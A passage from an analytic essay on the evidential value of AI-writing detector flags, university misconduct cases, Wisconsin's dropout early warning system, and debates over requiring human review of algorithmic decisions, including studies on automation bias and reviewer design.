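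*Style as a Confound* (2026) sorts 13 publicly available detectors into three groups. One group works directly from word statistics like these. "Zero-shot" detectors use the probabilities of one or more language models to estimate whether AI wrote a text, without training on labelled examples. Classifiers learn to distinguish human from AI writing by training on large collections of both. Turnitin, whose detector is involved in most of the disputes below, trained its software on AI text and on academic writing from its own archive, according to the University of Melbourne's *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool*.

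The scores are easy to misread. A Turnitin score of 84% means that the software attributes 84% of the text to AI. Other detectors return a probability. Readers often take this for the detector's degree of certainty, which can also be misleading. Neither number is the chance that the student cheated, and neither shows whether the course allowed AI use.

### How often detectors are wrong

In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven early detectors wrongly labelled more than half of a set of TOEFL essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. Later tests by Turnitin and ETS found little or no bias against non-native speakers in longer essays. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes the early result in detail. Liang's team also tested essays that ChatGPT had rewritten. When ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays,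 the detectors flagged far fewer of them, so a student could lower her chance of being flagged by having AI rewrite her work. When ChatGPT simplified essays by American eighth-graders, the detectors flagged more of them.

The later tests are only partly reassuring. Turnitin tested its own product and reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under its 300-word minimum. In a 2024 study, ETS built its detectors specifically for GRE essays, so they were tailored to the kind of text they were tested on. There is still little independent evidence on how current commercial detectors perform on writing by non-native students.

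Detectors also vary widely in quality. In 2025, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas compared three commercial detectors with a free one. The commercial ones did better, and the best, Pangram, could wrongly flag no more than 0.5% of human-written text while still catching nearly all the AI text. The researchers tested the detectors on reviews, news articles and CVs rather than student essays. Still, the University of Melbourne, which has kept Turnitin's detector, reasonably complains that critics often cite free tools known to be poor.

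AI use is harder to detect in texts written only partly by AI. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites research in which detectors performed poorly when human and AI sentences alternated or a person had edited the AI's sentences. Most AI-assisted assignments are probably mixed in this way. *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (Jha, 2026) reports Turnitin's finding that 53.6% of Australian submissions used some AI, while only 10% were more than 80% AI-written.

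Even a low error rate produces many wrongful flags when a university checks many papers. Washington State University ran 148,547 assessments through Turnitin in autumn 2024. Turnitin claims to wrongly flag 1–2% of human-written papers. A 1% rate would mean about 1,485 wrongful flags, according to *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026), the memo announcing that the university had dropped the tool. This estimate is slightly too high because only work that students wrote themselves can be wrongly flagged, but the total would still exceed 1,000 unless AI had written about a third or more of the papers.

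### What a flag is worth as evidence

Suppose students hand in 10,000 essays and AI wrote 5% of them. The detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | AI-written | Written by the student | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 190 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,310 | 9,410 |
| All essays | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The detector flags only 2% of the honest students, but 32% of the students it flags are honest. A misconduct panel told that "the detector is wrong 2% of the time" can easily confuse the two figures. The share of flagged students who are honest also depends on how common cheating is. If AI wrote only 1% of the essays, 71% of the flagged students would be honest, and if it wrote 20%, only 9% would be. Universities rarely know the true share of AI-written essays, and estimates like Turnitin's come from the detector itself.

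An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose a tenth of the students are non-native speakers who cheat as often as the others, and the detector wrongly flags 10% of their honest essays but only 1.1% of everybody else's. It still wrongly flags 2% of honest essays overall. But 95 of the 135 non-native speakers it flags (70%) are innocent, compared with 21% of the other flagged students.

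A second piece of evidence can help a lot if it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first. The table shows who would remain under suspicion if the university acted only when both pieces of evidence pointed to AI. All the rates are invented.

| Second piece of evidence | AI users still suspected | Honest students still suspected | Honest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 190 | 32% |
| A similar detector, which flags 95% of the AI users and 90% of the honest students again | 380 | 171 | 31% |
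| An interview about the essay, which 70% of the AI users and 10% of the honest students fail | 280 | 19 | 6% |
| The same interview, if 40% of the honest students fail | 280 | 76 | 21% |

A second detector that also measures predictability adds almost nothing, because both are likely to flag an essay in simple, regular English. The interview removes most of the wrongful flags but also clears 120 students who used AI. It becomes much less useful if honest students fail it because they are nervous, struggle with spoken English or wrote the essay five months ago. It would also be less useful if the interviewer knew the detector's score and took every hesitation as a sign of guilt.

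A human reader might also supply independent evidence. Jenna Russell and colleagues found in 2025 that five people who often used chatbots for writing misjudged only one of 300 articles when they decided by majority vote. They did worse individually, and Davis notes that even experts can wrongly accuse 4% or more of human writers. The five readers also had no score to influence them, unlike a lecturer who rereads an essay after seeing "100% AI".

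### Thousands of referrals at one university

*University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025), an Australian Broadcasting Corporation report, describes how Australian Catholic University (ACU) came close to treating flags as verdicts. According to internal documents, the university registered nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, and about 90% of the referrals concerned AI. ACU called these figures "substantially overstated". It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and AI accounted for about half of the confirmed breaches.

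These numbers are hard to reconcile. If 90 of every 100 referrals concerned AI, at most 10 confirmed breaches could have concerned anything else. If AI made up only half of the confirmed breaches, there were at most about 20 confirmed breaches per 100 referrals. With 25 dismissals, that leaves at least 55 referrals. Unless the 90% figure is far too high, most referrals led to neither a dismissal nor a confirmed breach, perhaps because staff treated them as minor poor practice or had not finished with them. The dismissal rate is therefore a poor guide to how many students ACU wrongly accused.

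ACU took six months to clear a final-year nursing student, during which her transcript read "results withheld". She believes this is partly why she missed out on a graduate job. The detector's report on a student paramedic's essay attributed 84% of it to AI. When he asked for further evidence, he received a copy of the essay without the highlighting. Integrity officers asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories, a practice ACU says it has stopped. The university says it immediately dismissed any case in which the detector's report was the only evidence, but emails and documents obtained by the ABC indicate that staff regularly relied on the report alone.

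Students whose writing is flagged as AI-generated have to explain a calculation they cannot see. UMSU, the University of Melbourne's student union, quotes a student who was asked only one question at the hearing, whether there was any reason the writing might have come up as AI-generated. The university dropped the allegation a week later.

Australian Catholic University had known about problems with Turnitin's AI detector for more than a year, according to its internal documents, before it switched the tool off on 17 March 2025. *Turnitin AI indicator tool* (2025), the university's notice to staff, called the switch-off a pilot and told lecturers to provide supporting evidence with any referral. Washington State already barred cases based on a detector alone, but students were still accused and taken to hearings on that basis. Between 2023 and 2025, 33% of its AI hearings ended in a finding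 of "not responsible", with no penalty, because instructors had submitted no other evidence.

### What ombudsmen and courts have decided

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student ombudsman for England and Wales, holds that the university, not the student, bears the burden of proof in misconduct cases. Universities usually need only show that misconduct is more likely than not. In the invented example, a flag alone would meet that standard, because 68% of the flagged students had used AI. The standard therefore offers students little protection unless the panel looks at other evidence. The OIA's *Casework note* recommends asking for notes and drafts, comparing the work with the student's earlier work, and considering whether a disability or a first language other than English might explain the style.

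One university failed to do most of this. In a July 2025 case described in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), the panel recorded that an international student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the interview transcript showed that the student had only mentioned looking up synonyms on Google. The panel did not consider drafts, although its own procedures called for them, or ask whether the detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers. The OIA told the university to reconsider, but judged its separate finding of collusion reasonable. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) says that substantial research has found detectors less reliable for non-native speakers, but the later tests show that this claim is too broad for long essays.

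In another summary, also called *AI and academic misconduct*, the panel examined an autistic student's essay and compared it with earlier work, but the university later reversed the panel's decision. The panel had not properly considered the student's planning notes or disclosed all the essays it used for comparison. The detector had also flagged an earlier essay by the same student, who was cleared that time. Repeated flags can look like a pattern of cheating when they only reflect one person's style, much as Tomasz's three warnings all came from the same unrecorded training.

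New York trial judge Randy Sue Marber (2026) annulled a finding against Orion Newby in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*. Newby was an autistic first-year student whose essay Turnitin had scored as 100% AI. His professor reported him, and the academic integrity officer then wrote that the professor had found him responsible. The professor told Newby by email that he had expected the officer's team to make its own decision, so the professor and the officer had apparently each left the verdict to the other. The officer later said that a group of faculty had reviewed the evidence, and he turned down the appeal against his own decision himself.

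Marber held that the email undermined the accusation, that Newby should have had an adviser, and that an appeal to the same person was not a real appeal. She also criticised the officer for ignoring two other detectors that had classified the essay as human-written. Results from additional detectors are weak evidence of either guilt or innocence, but the university did not explain why it accepted one detector's result and ignored the others. She did not rule on whether Turnitin's software is reliable. According to Newsday, the professor was also suspicious because he thought the essay too advanced for a first-year student and because it cited works he had not assigned.

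Courts can uphold penalties based on better-supported accusations. Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, reports that a court found substantial evidence for the University of Minnesota's decision to expel a student and upheld it. Faculty had said that the exam answers themselves showed signs of AI.

### Exam-monitoring software

Software that monitors online exams typically records the student through a webcam and flags moments when she looks away, another voice is audible or her face disappears. A reviewer can check a flag by watching the recording, which may show that the student was only picking up a dropped pen. In a 2021 experiment at the University of Twente, six of 30 students cheated on purpose and the monitoring tool Proctorio flagged none of them, so a lecturer who watched only the flagged recordings would have missed all six. A year later,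 Deborah Yoder-Himes and colleagues found that a different tool was more likely to flag students with darker skin. Both tools may have improved since.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System estimated each younger student's chance of finishing high school on time, with the aim of getting students help. It relied mainly on attendance, suspensions, changes of school and test results, but also used the student's school and personal characteristics such as race and family income. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* gives the cut-off as 78.5 out of 100. The system labelled a student high-risk if their score plus a margin of error, usually about three points, was still below the cut-off.

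Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, analysed about 215,000 students. About 97% of those the software labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with just under 70% of those it labelled high-risk. The labels therefore separated groups with different graduation rates, but most high-risk students still graduated on time. Some of them may have done so because the label led to them getting help.

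The news site The Markup reported in 2023 that the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students, according to the department's internal analysis. Perdomo and colleagues seem to report the opposite problem. Among students whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, white students had scores of around 35 and non-white students closer to 60, so a school that started with the lowest scores would help the white students first.

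Both can be true if the false alarm rate is the share of eventual graduates who were flagged. Suppose 400 of 1,000 students in one group fall below the cut-off and are flagged, compared with 50 of 1,000 in another. In both groups, 70% of flagged students and 95% of the others graduate. The system would then have flagged 33% of the graduates in the first group and 4% in the second, even though flagged students are equally likely to graduate in both. A group with more students at risk can therefore have a much higher false alarm rate even if the software underestimates that group's need for help.

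Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the labels helped by comparing students just on either side of the cut-off. These students were nearly alike, so a higher graduation rate among those labelled high-risk would suggest that the label had brought them useful help. They estimated a gain of about 5 percentage points, with a 95% range from −2 to 12, so the label may have helped considerably or not at all.

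Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual scores. One model used everything known about each student, and another used only facts about the school and district, such as size, budget and local income. Of the 11% of students with the lowest scores in each model, 61% graduated on time under the individual model and 68% under the school and district model. They argue that if help adds 5 percentage points to the chance of graduating for anyone who is not almost certain to graduate, helping either group would lead to the same number of extra graduates. In a year group of 65,000, that would be about 360.

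This conclusion depends on how the help works. If it instead worked for one in eight of the students who would otherwise fail to graduate on time, choosing students individually would produce about 350 extra graduates, and choosing them by school about 290. Wisconsin never tried the school-based approach, which would miss struggling students in good schools. But five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and this approach could direct money to smaller classes and better buildings without labeling any child.

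### Flags that people believe and flags they ignore

About a third of Wisconsin's districts did not regularly log in to see the scores. The state advised schools to start with high-risk students, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it did not prescribe what to do for them or systematically record what schools did. The department withdrew the scores in October 2023 while it considered the system's future.

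Staff at ACU caused harm by believing the flags. Ignoring every flag would also have caused harm, because students who had AI write their essays would have received the same degrees as those who did the work. But a student cannot get back six lost months, while universities can look for better evidence before they accuse anyone.

How many wrongful flags a school can tolerate depends on what it does with them. If a counsellor offers tutoring to ten students and seven would have graduated anyway, the school has spent some money on extra lessons for those seven. Even this may do harm. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues that dropout prediction stigmatises students however accurate it is. A teacher who sees "high risk" beside a student's name may also expect less of that student. The risk grows if the school later uses the scores for something else. If it kept the same ten students out of a demanding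 course because they seemed likely to fail, seven would lose their places because of a wrong prediction.

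## Reasons for and against insisting that a person decide

Many people think that a human being should decide whether someone gets a job, loses one or passes a course. Their main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A serious decision about someone should depend on the facts of that person's case.
2. An automated tool uses only the features that someone has recorded.
3. An attentive person can notice other relevant facts.
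4. Therefore an attentive person should decide.

### An applicant with a gap and a pupil with an odd essay

Ruth's parsed record shows a fourteen-month employment gap with no explanation. The first premise seems right in her case. The company wants to know whether she can run its stores, and if it rejects her because people with gaps tend to do worse, it is judging her by other people's careers.

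The second premise is true of her record, but only because of how the company set up its software. The company could add a box for the reason behind a gap, or use a language model that reads the line in her CV. More boxes would help other applicants too, but no form has room for everything. For example, few employers would think to ask whether an applicant has booked a forklift test.

A recruiter who phones Ruth can learn both facts, as the third premise says, but may not use them well. Someone who can notice more relevant facts can also notice more irrelevant ones. The recruiter might admire Ruth for looking after her father, or might worry that Ruth will need more time off, in which case Ruth would have been better off with a tool that ignored gaps.

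The essay raises a different problem. A history teacher asks why Parliament went to war with Charles I, and a pupil called Leila answers with a letter from a London merchant to his brother. The letter covers the main causes and weighs them sensibly, but it lacks the linking words that good essays usually contain. A scoring engine gives it 9 out of 20. The engine has the whole essay, so no fact is missing and the second premise is irrelevant here. It gives a low mark because few of the good essays in its training data looked like this one.

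The argument for a human decision is stronger for Leila than for Ruth. Leila needs somebody to judge her work, and an attentive teacher could see that the letter answers the question. Collecting more facts would not help her. Ruth mainly needs somebody to complete her record. A clerk could phone her, enter the reason for her gap and let the software score her again.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also requires that the appointed person be attentive in practice and that her discoveries improve more decisions than her mistakes spoil. Nadia's queue is a reason to doubt the first requirement. *Discretion in Hiring* is a reason to doubt the second, because it found that managers' exceptions led to shorter stays among the people hired.

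### Judging a case on its own merits

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues for human decision-making on grounds that do not depend on people being more accurate. His argument rests on individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this ideal. A model fitted to past essays generalises by design, so even a more accurate one would not give Leila individual justice.

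Geddes (2022) argues in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that predictive tools in courts draw their authority from patterns in whole populations, while the law has traditionally tried to evaluate the individual carefully. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions rely too heavily on what can be counted, which changes the decision itself. A school that marks essays by features software can measure may reward a different skill from the one it meant to teach.

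The obvious objection is that people generalise too. A teacher recognises a good argument because she has read hundreds of others, and a recruiter who thinks carers make reliable employees is applying a rule of thumb. A defender of individual justice might reply that a person can ask whether her rule fits the case in front of her. That is a real advantage, but it makes decisions less consistent. Another teacher might give Leila 9 for ignoring the usual form, and a classmate who wrote a dull, correct essay could fairly ask why Leila was excused from the rules.

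In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who is sceptical of such a right, discusses when general evidence is good enough. He gives the example of a laptop that shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Because the screen is usually blue, the laptop's owner, who is out, believes it is blue now. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue. Both have good grounds for the belief, but if the screen had been another colour, the friend would probably have noticed and the owner would not.

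Huq sees no obvious objection to using evidence like the owner's for predictions. He thinks that findings about what someone did in the past are different, particularly when they lead to blame. Hiring involves a prediction, while an accusation of cheating concerns a past act. If a student naturally writes predictable prose, a detector may flag her essay whether or not she used AI, so the flag resembles the owner's belief. Her drafts, by contrast, would probably look different if she had cheated. The distinction supports a demand for better evidence before a university punishes anyone, although Huq doubts that it can justify a general right to a human decision.

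### The case for a well-tested machine

Opponents of a right to a human decision argue that people judge inconsistently. Two recruiters can reach different conclusions about the same CV, and so can one recruiter at different times of day. Some recruiters are prejudiced, though many would deny it, and all of them get tired. An employer can test a tool by running it on 10,000 CVs, changing one detail at a time and measuring the effect. If the tool marks applicants down for career breaks, a correction applies to every later applicant, whereas retraining one recruiter doesn't change how her colleagues decide.

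Defenders of these tools can also point to American sentencing. In 2005 the Supreme Court stopped treating the federal sentencing guidelines, a simple scoring system, as binding, which gave judges more freedom to depart from them. Huq reports that differences between judges then increased sharply, and nearly doubled in some places. Some studies also found larger racial disparities. Elsewhere, probation officers who overrode a risk score made the predictions less accurate. The wider differences between sentences show that discretion can make the outcome depend more on who decides, though they do not prove that the new sentences were worse, since that depends on what punishment is for.

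Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious official looked into the result and found the mistake. Huq takes her case seriously as a reason to give everyone such an official, but argues that a policy has to be judged by all the errors it causes and prevents, and that officials who correct a case like Taylor's may introduce errors into others.

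He makes the same point about exam grades in an essay for the online magazine Psyche. If most appeals come from wealthy parents whose children deserved their low grades, human reviewers may raise many of those grades and increase the total number of errors. Suppose 25 parents appeal and only five of the grades are wrong. A reviewer who raises four of those five and eight of the other 20 corrects four errors, makes eight new ones, and mainly helps the families who know how to complain.

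Huq also does not accept that a human decision is always more dignified. A hurried official may humiliate an applicant or dislike her, and some people would rather not have a stranger discuss their failings. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, most applicants who had a choice picked the AI interviewer, which fits this view.

His alternative is a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards of performance. He adds that it should respect due process, privacy and equality, but leaves the details for later work. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums up his position as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

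Under this right, Ruth could demand that the company test how its software treats gaps and correct any unjustified penalty, but she could not demand a phone call. Leila could ask for an engine that the developer has tested on unusual essays. If it passed the test and still got hers wrong, she might have no complaint left, because the right judges a system by its overall record. Binns would say that this leaves out what Leila is owed.

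The proposal also depends on knowing whether a tool is well calibrated, which employers may be unable to establish because they rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed. Industry standards protect applicants very little if the whole industry tests its tools badly. *A Right to a Human Decision* accepts part of this point, saying that employers should abandon machine evaluation if no good measure tracks job performance. But it includes hiring among the decisions that machines could feasibly make, because employers make many hiring decisions and hold a lot of past data. Length of stay was a usable measure for the call-centre jobs in *Discretion in Hiring*, but it would be a poor one for a head teacher or an editor.

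Huq's argument is also limited because it concerns decisions by governments, which have duties that private employers may not share. In addition, he wrote in 2020 that there was no strong evidence yet of automation bias with machine-learning tools. The later experiments on hiring provide some, since wrong or biased advice changed people's choices. These results make automation bias a more serious worry than he allowed, but they also support his doubt that an added person would reliably catch a tool's errors.

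### Why Green thinks oversight policies fail twice

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) shares the worry about automated tools but rejects the usual remedy of requiring human oversight. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasized human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

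According to Green, these policies fail first because people cannot do what the policies require. An organization can easily satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having a person approve everything. Discretion helps only if people know when to use it, and much of the research he reviews found that they don't. London police officers, for example, believed a facial recognition system's matches about three times as often as the matches were correct. American judges often departed from risk scores, but frequently to detain people the tool had recommended releasing. Explanations, which are often part of meaningful review, made people in some experiments trust wrong recommendations more.

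The policies also fail because they make a poor tool look acceptable. Officials who think a tool is too inaccurate to decide alone can add a human reviewer and buy it anyway. Green cites Austria's public employment service, which praised its algorithm as objective and precise but answered critics by calling it a mere second opinion. He finds a similar contradiction in a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that approved the use of a risk score in criminal sentencing, partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. But there is no reason to use a score unless it sometimes changes a sentence, and in that case the court needed to know whether it was accurate.

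The evidence for the first failure is broad, but most of it comes from laboratories, courts and policing, and predates the current generation of language models. It is also mixed, since Green mentions child welfare staff in Pennsylvania who did catch many of a tool's errors. The evidence for the second failure consists of examples, and nobody seems to have measured how often organisations bought tools they would have rejected without the promise of human review. The mechanism is still plausible, and it does not require anyone to act in bad faith.

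Green does not conclude that software should decide alone. He wants the institution to justify the tool before using it. Some uses would be banned outright. For the rest, the role of the software would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how far rigorous tests support the tool. The examples in this table are not his:

| | Little discretion needed | Much discretion needed |
|---|---|---|
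| Tool has tested well | Mostly or only software: marking multiple-choice answers | Mostly or only people, with the tool if research shows a benefit: marking history essays |
| Tool is unreliable | Mostly or only people, with the tool if research shows a benefit: checking nurses' registrations with a parser that misreads certificates | Only people: deciding whether to expel a student whom a weak detector has flagged |

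An institution that wants people and software to work together would also have to show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests experiments, first with members of the public and then with the professionals who will use the tool, followed by monitoring once it is in use. The public or an elected body would review the evidence and could refuse permission.

This proposal sensibly shifts the burden of proof away from the rejected applicant, who at present has to show that the review failed even though the employer has all the records. It suits a city government better than a private company, which has no council to consult. A small school could not run its own trials, but vendors or exam boards could run them for many schools, provided that someone independent checked the results.

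### Who takes the blame

A reviewer can also be useful to an organisation without correcting anything, by taking the blame when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system may shield the system and its builders from blame, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

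Nadia is in this position. Her employer chose the software, set the pass mark and gave her 15 seconds for each case. If a wrongly rejected applicant complains, the log shows Nadia's name beside the decision. The company can discipline her and leave the target and the software unchanged, so the next reviewer will make the same mistake.

After Detroit police wrongfully arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief similarly blamed "sloppy" detective work, as Green recounts. The companies behind the technology also blamed the people who used it. The department disciplined a detective and his commanding officer, though the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated properly and deserved some of the blame, but they had not decided to buy such an unreliable system.

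A fair way to divide responsibility is to ask what each person could have changed. A recruiter with an hour, a full file and the authority to overrule the software is responsible if she doesn't look at the file. If a target leaves her only 15 seconds, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever set it. The software vendor may also share responsibility, the issue in the claim against Workday.

### One odd rule at ten employers

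The arguments so far have concerned single decisions. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman ask what changes when many employers use the same rule. They first argue that a single arbitrary rejection usually does not wrong the applicant. They call a rule arbitrary if it serves the employer's own aims badly, as when a manager interviews only people with purple shoelaces. The manager is foolish, but she has no general duty to strangers to pursue her own interests efficiently. A rejection that discriminates or breaks a promise is wrong for other reasons.

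An applicant whom one employer rejects for wearing black shoelaces can apply elsewhere, unless every employer buys software with the same odd rule. Creel and Hellman argue that shutting someone out of something as important as work needs a justification, and that a rule that does not even help the employers has none. Even a useful rule may not have a strong enough justification.

Suppose a group of suitable people all apply to the same ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a particular person is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in 10 million. If all ten use one tool that makes the same errors everywhere, the chance is 20%.

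| How the employers decide | Wrongful rejections in total | People rejected by all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent methods | 2,000 | Almost certainly none |
| One shared tool | 2,000 | 200 |
| Nine share a tool, one decides independently | 2,000 | 40 |
| One shared tool, with an independent reviewer at each employer | 2,200 | About 70 |

In the last row, each reviewer accepts 10% of the people the tool wrongly rejected and rejects 5% of those it rightly passed. This makes each employer's decisions slightly worse, with 22% of suitable applicants now rejected. But the number of suitable applicants rejected by every employer falls by almost two-thirds, because anyone the tool wrongly rejects has ten chances of finding a reviewer who disagrees with it. An employer that measured only its own accuracy would dismiss the reviewers without seeing this benefit.

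The advantage of having several people review applicants disappears if their judgements are not independent. Recruiters who see the same low score may all defer to it, and ten recruiters who distrust career gaps would all reject an applicant who has one, even without software. Using tools from different vendors may not help either, because tools trained on similar data can make similar mistakes.

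Creel and Hellman's own remedy, which does not require a person to decide, is to choose at random for each decision among models that are about equally accurate. Such models can misjudge different applicants, so an applicant whom one model misjudges would have a chance with another. Employers should lose little by this if the models really are equally good. It would be harder to defend to a worker facing dismissal, who could reasonably object that a random choice between models had decided whether he kept his job.

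### Accuracy, a hearing and someone to answer for the decision

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three claims: that people decide more accurately than automated tools, that those being judged are owed a hearing, and that someone must be answerable for the decision.

Experiments on cases with known answers can settle the claim about accuracy, at least for a particular job or exam. The results so far differ by task, so even if software were better than people at predicting who would stay in a call-centre job, a person might still mark Leila's essay more accurately.

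A hearing can be valuable because it brings out new facts. To find out how often it does, an employer could record what workers said before a dismissal, whether the software already had that information, and whether the decision changed. Being heard may also make people more willing to accept a decision against them. Huq cites research that links a hearing with later compliance with the law, though other researchers have challenged it. Some people believe that a worker is owed a hearing even if it changes nothing. Accuracy tests can't refute that belief, but evidence on costs and on how hearings feel still matters. If most workers leave hearings humiliated, it is harder to say that hearings express respect.

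The claim to a hearing also justifies less than its supporters sometimes assume. It is a strong reason to speak to one worker before dismissing him, but a weaker reason to interview all 2,000 applicants for a call-centre job. It does not settle who should make the decision afterwards, although a hearing is pointless if the listener cannot change the outcome.

Someone can be answerable for decisions without making each one. A named director could approve the cut-off, keep the records, explain rejections and bear the consequences of mistakes, while software sorts the applications. The relevant evidence that someone is answerable is what happened after earlier errors: who could change the rule, whether they did, and who bore the consequences. A human signature on each decision is poor evidence of answerability. In Orion Newby's case at Adelphi University, two people took part in the decision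 and neither seems to have taken responsibility for it.

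## Ways to design the work so that reviewers pay attention

An employer or school can change a reviewer's work before she decides, while she goes through her queue, or after the decisions have gone out. Most of these changes address only one failure.

### Judging before seeing the tool's answer

If Nadia records her own score first, she cannot anchor on the software's. In the earlier example, she would enter 72, then see the software's 50 and have to ask why the two differ. Her company would also have a record of her unaided judgement, which it needs to tell whether the tool improves her decisions. The company also needs a rule for large gaps, such as sending the case to a second reader. Otherwise, she may move her score towards the software's to avoid an argument.

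The best evidence comes from medicine. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians made diagnoses without AI advice, with advice alongside the clinical information, or with advice after a first diagnosis. They did best when they diagnosed first and worst without advice. Those who diagnosed first studied the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling correct advice from incorrect. But the order made no clear difference in *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial. Clinicians averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it came second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinicians with only their usual resources averaged 75%, and the AI alone scored 90%.

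People who have committed themselves to an answer may also defend it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at cases in which 27 participants had first given a different answer from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale went with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. This reluctance to switch protects bad judgements as well as good ones. *The Devil's Advocate*, which concerns an experiment with 30 experienced rehabilitation physicians, argues that senior experts may take late advice as a challenge to their standing. Judging first is therefore better suited to recruiters who follow the software too readily than to those who already dislike it.

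It also costs the most of all these measures, because the reviewer has to do the whole job herself before the tool contributes anything.

### Making people stop and think

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several "cognitive forcing functions", one of which was having people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion. They took the idea from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a doctor's first impression. They asked 199 people online to look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, answer alone first, or wait 30 seconds for them to appear.

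| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong advice, but it made almost no difference to overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the figures imply that when it was correct, people got about 67% right with forcing and 72% with immediate advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes the same tradeoff, in which people follow bad advice less often but also follow good advice less often. The tradeoff may be worthwhile for a manager who reviews dismissals, because someone loses a job if the manager follows wrong advice, while hesitating over correct advice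 delays the decision by a few days.

The three forcing designs did not differ detectably. A 30-second wait may therefore have worked about as well as a full independent judgement, and it takes far less effort, but the groups were too small to be sure. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was also larger on average for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the reviewers who most need to improve may improve least.

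Later results are mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, lists cognitive forcing among the methods with positive effects. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on psychiatric violence risk in which three forcing methods did not reduce bias from AI recommendations. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people found it tiring to write an answer first, and doing so did not protect them from the AI's mistakes. They relied on the AI more once they no longer had to write first.

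A bigger problem is that a design can make people rely less on advice without helping them judge when to rely on it. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer logic questions from a law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in a jar. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Some of the advice came with a disclaimer, some had its uncertain words highlighted, and some left out the direct answer. People followed wrong advice less often with these changes, but mostly because they followed all advice less often. Only the disclaimer helped people choose when to rely on the model, and only on the logic questions.

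An employer could also require reviewers to answer a question, such as "What is the best reason to interview this person?", before they see the recommendation. This addresses the selective search that made Ruth's gap so easy to find. Answering the question without reading the application is harder than ticking a box marked "reviewed", though a tired recruiter can paste the same sentence into every file. The association test that Wilson and colleagues gave some participants beforehand is a weaker example to follow, because it did not clearly reduce their reliance on the tool.

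### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

A reviewer who sees only a score does not know what to check. If the software adds "forklift licence expired in March", she can check that against the application in seconds. If it adds "limited leadership potential", checking the claim takes as long as judging the applicant. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the problem independently.

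Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues studied 3,855 diagnostic decisions by 257 medical students. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. For a tool that is right 85% of the time, the average gain would be about 3 points. An employer might reasonably welcome this gain, but it comes from cases where the tool was already right, and the explanations make reviewers worse at catching its errors.

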